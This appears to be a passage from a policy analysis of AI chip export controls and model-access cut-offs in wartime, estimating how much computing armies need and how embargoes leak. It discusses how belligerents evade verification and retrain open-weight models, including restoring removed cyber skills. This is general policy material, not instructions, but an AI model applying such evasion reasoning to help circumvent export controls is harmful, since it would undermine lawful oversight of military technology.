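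Model access is the closest equivalent to Starlink in AI, because a provider can refuse every account it has not approved. A smuggled AI chip, by contrast, works without any connection to Nvidia. However, a barred model user can often switch to a different model, whereas Starlink had no equally good substitute at the front.

Control over a service also gives the provider power over the side it is helping. In November 2026 President Zelenskyy complained that curbs on Starshield, SpaceX's military network, were hampering Ukraine's drone defences. SpaceX denied slowing the network, according to Newsroom America.

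### What verification would still miss

The Chip Security Act's main requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not cover chips that stay where they are. Chip makers could add delay checks to some of these chips through a software update, but the owner would have to install it. An honest data centre operator might do so to keep its warranty or its supply of new chips, but an army with smuggled H100s would have strong reasons to refuse.

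Under US rules, BIS also has little authority over chips that other countries design and make without American technology. Huawei has no obligation to run landmark servers for Washington, so a state at war that can get enough chips from Huawei does not need to defeat any American verification method. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers may turn to foreign suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location or be disabled remotely.

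Once a state at war has downloaded an open-weight model, no provider can close its account or see its requests. Verifiers could still look for the chips that run the model, but they would have little to find if it is small enough to run on a single server.

Inspections, video checks and return requests all need the host's cooperation. A government that supports the belligerent can refuse inspectors entry, and a data centre can disconnect its chips from the landmark server. Refusal can at least prompt the seller to act, as when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed after inspections were blocked. But inspectors cannot ask to see a site they do not know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret weapons programme.

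A government that locates smuggled chips in a belligerent's data centre can punish the intermediaries and stop supplying them, but the chips will keep running unless it also has a way to switch them off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before it could connect. This would make chips more like Starlink terminals, but it would also worry foreign customers, who might fear losing their computers in a dispute with Washington.

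## How much computing a state at war needs

The case against unverified embargoes holds only if enough leaks through to matter, which depends on what the state at war wants computing for. A drone needs one small chip, and an intelligence staff can run an existing AI model on a few dozen data-centre chips, but training a new leading model takes tens of thousands.

### Chips inside weapons

The Nvidia Jetson modules that Ukraine keeps finding in Russian weapons are cheap. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* prices the module in the V2U drone at $249. In the US smuggling case over 27 servers, each H100 cost about $35,000, as much as 140 modules. Russia could equip 10,000 drones with these modules for about $2.5 million. Even if smugglers charged five times the normal price, the 10,000 modules would cost about as much as 350 H100s.

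Nvidia's Jetson modules seem to make weapons more accurate rather than make them possible. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found that a Jetson lets Russia's Lancet-3 drone seek and track objects on its own, and that Western parts give the drone targeting abilities it would otherwise lack. Without those parts, Russia could probably still build a drone that a human operator steers. A missile also needs many other electronics. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists identified 35 components in the S-71 missile, including the Jetson.

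Smuggled H100s are too large and use too much power to replace these modules in a drone, but they can help an army train the small models that the modules run.

### Servers that run existing models

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if the chips running it can together hold all its parameters in memory. For the largest models, memory therefore sets the minimum number of chips. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1,560 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so the parameters alone require 20 H100s. The chips also need memory for the text that users send.

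*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends running Kimi K3 on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or at least 16 B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, at $64 an hour. One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that 16 H200s were enough. The table converts these set-ups to H100-equivalents, treating a B300 as no faster than a B200.

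| Chips that ran one copy of Kimi K3 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 16 H200s | 16 |
| 8 B300s | 18 |
| 32 H100s | 32 |
| 16 B200s | 36 |

These set-ups are at or near the minimum, and Nvidia's instructions specify 32 H200s. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so it should need similar hardware. Running one copy costs about $560,000 a year at Hyperstack's price.

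Chinese military purchasing records suggest that many units want computing on this scale. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University, describes several requests. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model radar and infrared signatures using two open-weight models. Other units wanted DeepSeek models for translation, flight path analysis, command of groups of unmanned vehicles, and a training system for cyberattacks. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes a request for four A100 servers that could run password-cracking software.

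Two wider searches also found small quantities. According to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some of these buyers had hidden military or intelligence ties. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found contracts for only 97 AI chips.

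These records are better evidence of what military users want than of what they have. Many are requests, which do not prove delivery, and a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. Nvidia draws a different conclusion from the small numbers. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs. A leading developer's network may have 100,000 chips, but an army needs far fewer to run a model that someone else has trained.

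### Clusters that train new leading models

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If 2,000 H100s achieved 40 percent of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, such a run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 20 years. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are usually not worthwhile, partly because a developer that waits can start later with better chips and methods. Finishing in nine months would take about 53,000 H100s.

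The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training a leading model a year after Grok 4 would take more than 260,000 H100s for nine months. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had a total of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### A leak of 2,000 H100-equivalents

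Leaks of this size are realistic. Epoch AI lists several black-market deals of around 2,000 chips, including a single order described by one vendor. The table compares a leak of this size with each need.

| Need | Quantity required | What the leak provides |
|---|---|---|
| Modules for weapons | One per weapon | No modules, though the same money would buy 280,000 |
| Running Kimi K3 | 16–36 H100-equivalents per copy | 55–125 copies |
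| Training on the scale of Grok 4 in nine months | 53,000 H100-equivalents | 4 percent of the computing |

With 2,000 H100-equivalents, an army could use a model to assess around 300,000 intercepted messages a day, if each message takes 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The user with 16 H200s measured 147 tokens per second while the model answered 54 requests at once. At that rate, 125 such copies could generate about 1.6 billion tokens a day. Lambda, another cloud company, measured 298 tokens per second on 16 B200s, or about 1.4 billion a day for the same total computing.

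The leak would also let the army retrain a downloaded model on its own data. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 10 billion tokens of military text would take

6 × 104 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 2,000 H100s could do this in just over two hours. If the work went ten times slower, it would still take less than a day.

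A small cluster is easier to hide than one large enough to train leading models. Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists about 81,000 H100-equivalents there and 170 megawatts of power for the equipment. At the same ratio, 2,000 H100-equivalents would use about 4 megawatts and 53,000 would use about 110. An enemy is much more likely to notice and bomb the larger site.

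The result changes if the leak is much larger. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, more than 12 times what a run like Grok 4 requires. Those chips went to many buyers, so no single developer could use them all together, but China can clearly train its own models, while a smaller belligerent that gets 2,000 chips can only run models that others have trained.

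### How soon an embargo takes effect

A chip embargo denies a state at war new chips but leaves it the ones it already has. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, operators replaced about 0.45 percent of their A100s and H100s a year because of faults. At that rate, a state with 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year. Dust, power cuts and poor maintenance could make the rate much higher, but even if 10 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, almost 1,200 would still work after five years.

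Chips also stay useful for a long time. In July 2024 a Chinese military unit asked to rent computing on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, or on V100s, which date from 2017. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 in July 2026 on H100s, which first shipped in 2022. Commercial operators may replace chips sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a state that cannot buy newer chips has less reason to retire its old ones.

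Suppose a state has 10,000 H100-equivalents when its war begins and had planned to add 10,000 a year. Suppose also that a perfect embargo starts on the first day and no chips fail. The table applies this example to the lengths of three wars.

| War | Length | H100-equivalents without an embargo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | 12 days | 10,300 | 3% |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 44 days | 11,200 | 11% |
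| Russia and Ukraine, to November 2026 | 4 years 9 months | 57,500 | 83% |

A chip embargo that begins with the fighting has almost no effect on a short war. An embargo can have a large effect on a long war, or on any war if the embargo starts years beforehand. But advance warning gives the target time to stockpile, as Russia did with circuits before it invaded Ukraine.

A provider can cut off access to a model within hours. The army then has to switch to a downloaded model, which is typically a few months behind. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download. Hyperstack had it answering requests 11 minutes after starting the software. Adapting and testing military software that relied on the old model would take longer, perhaps weeks or months. That delay could matter a great deal in a 12-day war, but it would be a brief interruption in a war of several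 years. An army that expected a cut-off could install the replacement in advance.

The downloaded model may also be weaker at particular tasks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre, the released model solved 81 percent of problems on a difficult cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the restriction. The loss is modest, and an army with enough chips could try to restore the missing skill by retraining the model.

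### Whether a small leak defeats an embargo

Defenders of chip controls argue that an embargo can still work if leakage is small enough to limit how much computing the target state can do. CNAS (2023) argued that holding smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder China's ability to develop and deploy leading general-purpose models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial developers should also slow its military, which buys models from companies such as DeepSeek that trained many of them on American-designed chips.

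The controls also delayed military buyers. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 procurement records and found shortages and difficulties in buying. Costello wrote it for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. One military computing institute failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. Costello told The New York Times that the military adapted by lowering some technical requirements and buying through new intermediaries. He said this took about a year, which is longer than many wars last.

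Critics reply that the most important military uses need few chips. Finding targets, breaking into networks and planning operations all depend on running models, and a few dozen chips can do that. Costello's own conclusion that the controls had not stopped the Chinese military's access supports them. Narrower controls had already failed in this way before 2022, when the United States barred sales to Chinese military users but allowed them to other Chinese buyers. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* finds that American companies obeyed, but resellers inside China reliably got the chips to the military. CSIS treats this as a reason to embargo the whole country.

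Which side is right depends partly on the target. China trains its own leading models, so limits on the scale of training can hold back what its military eventually uses. Most other belligerents would never have trained a leading model and can download one, so an embargo that prevents large training runs denies them little.

How much computing a state at war needs also depends on how much its army gains from running more copies of a model. A state with 2,000 H100-equivalents has a hundredth of the computing of an opponent with 200,000. This may hardly matter for translating captured documents, since the smaller cluster could probably keep up, but it could matter a lot for finding flaws in enemy software, because more copies can search more code. Little public evidence shows how military results change with the amount of computing. The critics have a stronger case for tasks that an army can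 finish with a few copies, and the defenders for tasks where more copies keep helping.

### Whether denial speeds up domestic production

Another objection is that an embargo loses its effect over time because it encourages the target to make its own chips. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours fewer limits on technology exports, argued that blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 would speed up China's efforts to build a self-sufficient industry and deprive American companies of revenue they need for research. Nvidia had already reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions.

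Chinese production has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China's older lithography machines to be able to print millions of advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, this year. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

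The growth is less impressive when measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output this year equals 23 million. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, but Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western ones for several years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

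Selling China more AI chips might not have done much to slow its efforts to make its own. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports. Beijing has also told its AI developers to limit their use of foreign chips. The Chinese government evidently wants a domestic industry even when American chips are available. Still, the controls probably helped Huawei by removing a stronger competitor, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory held back its production. The net effect is uncertain, but selling more chips would increase China's computing power sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

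A small share of Nvidia's output would give a state enough computing power for a war. Huawei's production this year is more than 16 times the 53,000 H100-equivalents in the training example, and its Horinger site alone nominally exceeds that amount. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at only 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. If China were at war, an embargo could keep it well behind the United States but could not stop it from training its own models.

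Few other belligerents could respond by making their own advanced chips, so growth in Chinese production matters more to a state such as Iran than growth in its own. If Huawei eventually has chips to spare, an American embargo that helped it expand will have created another supplier for the states Washington wants to cut off.
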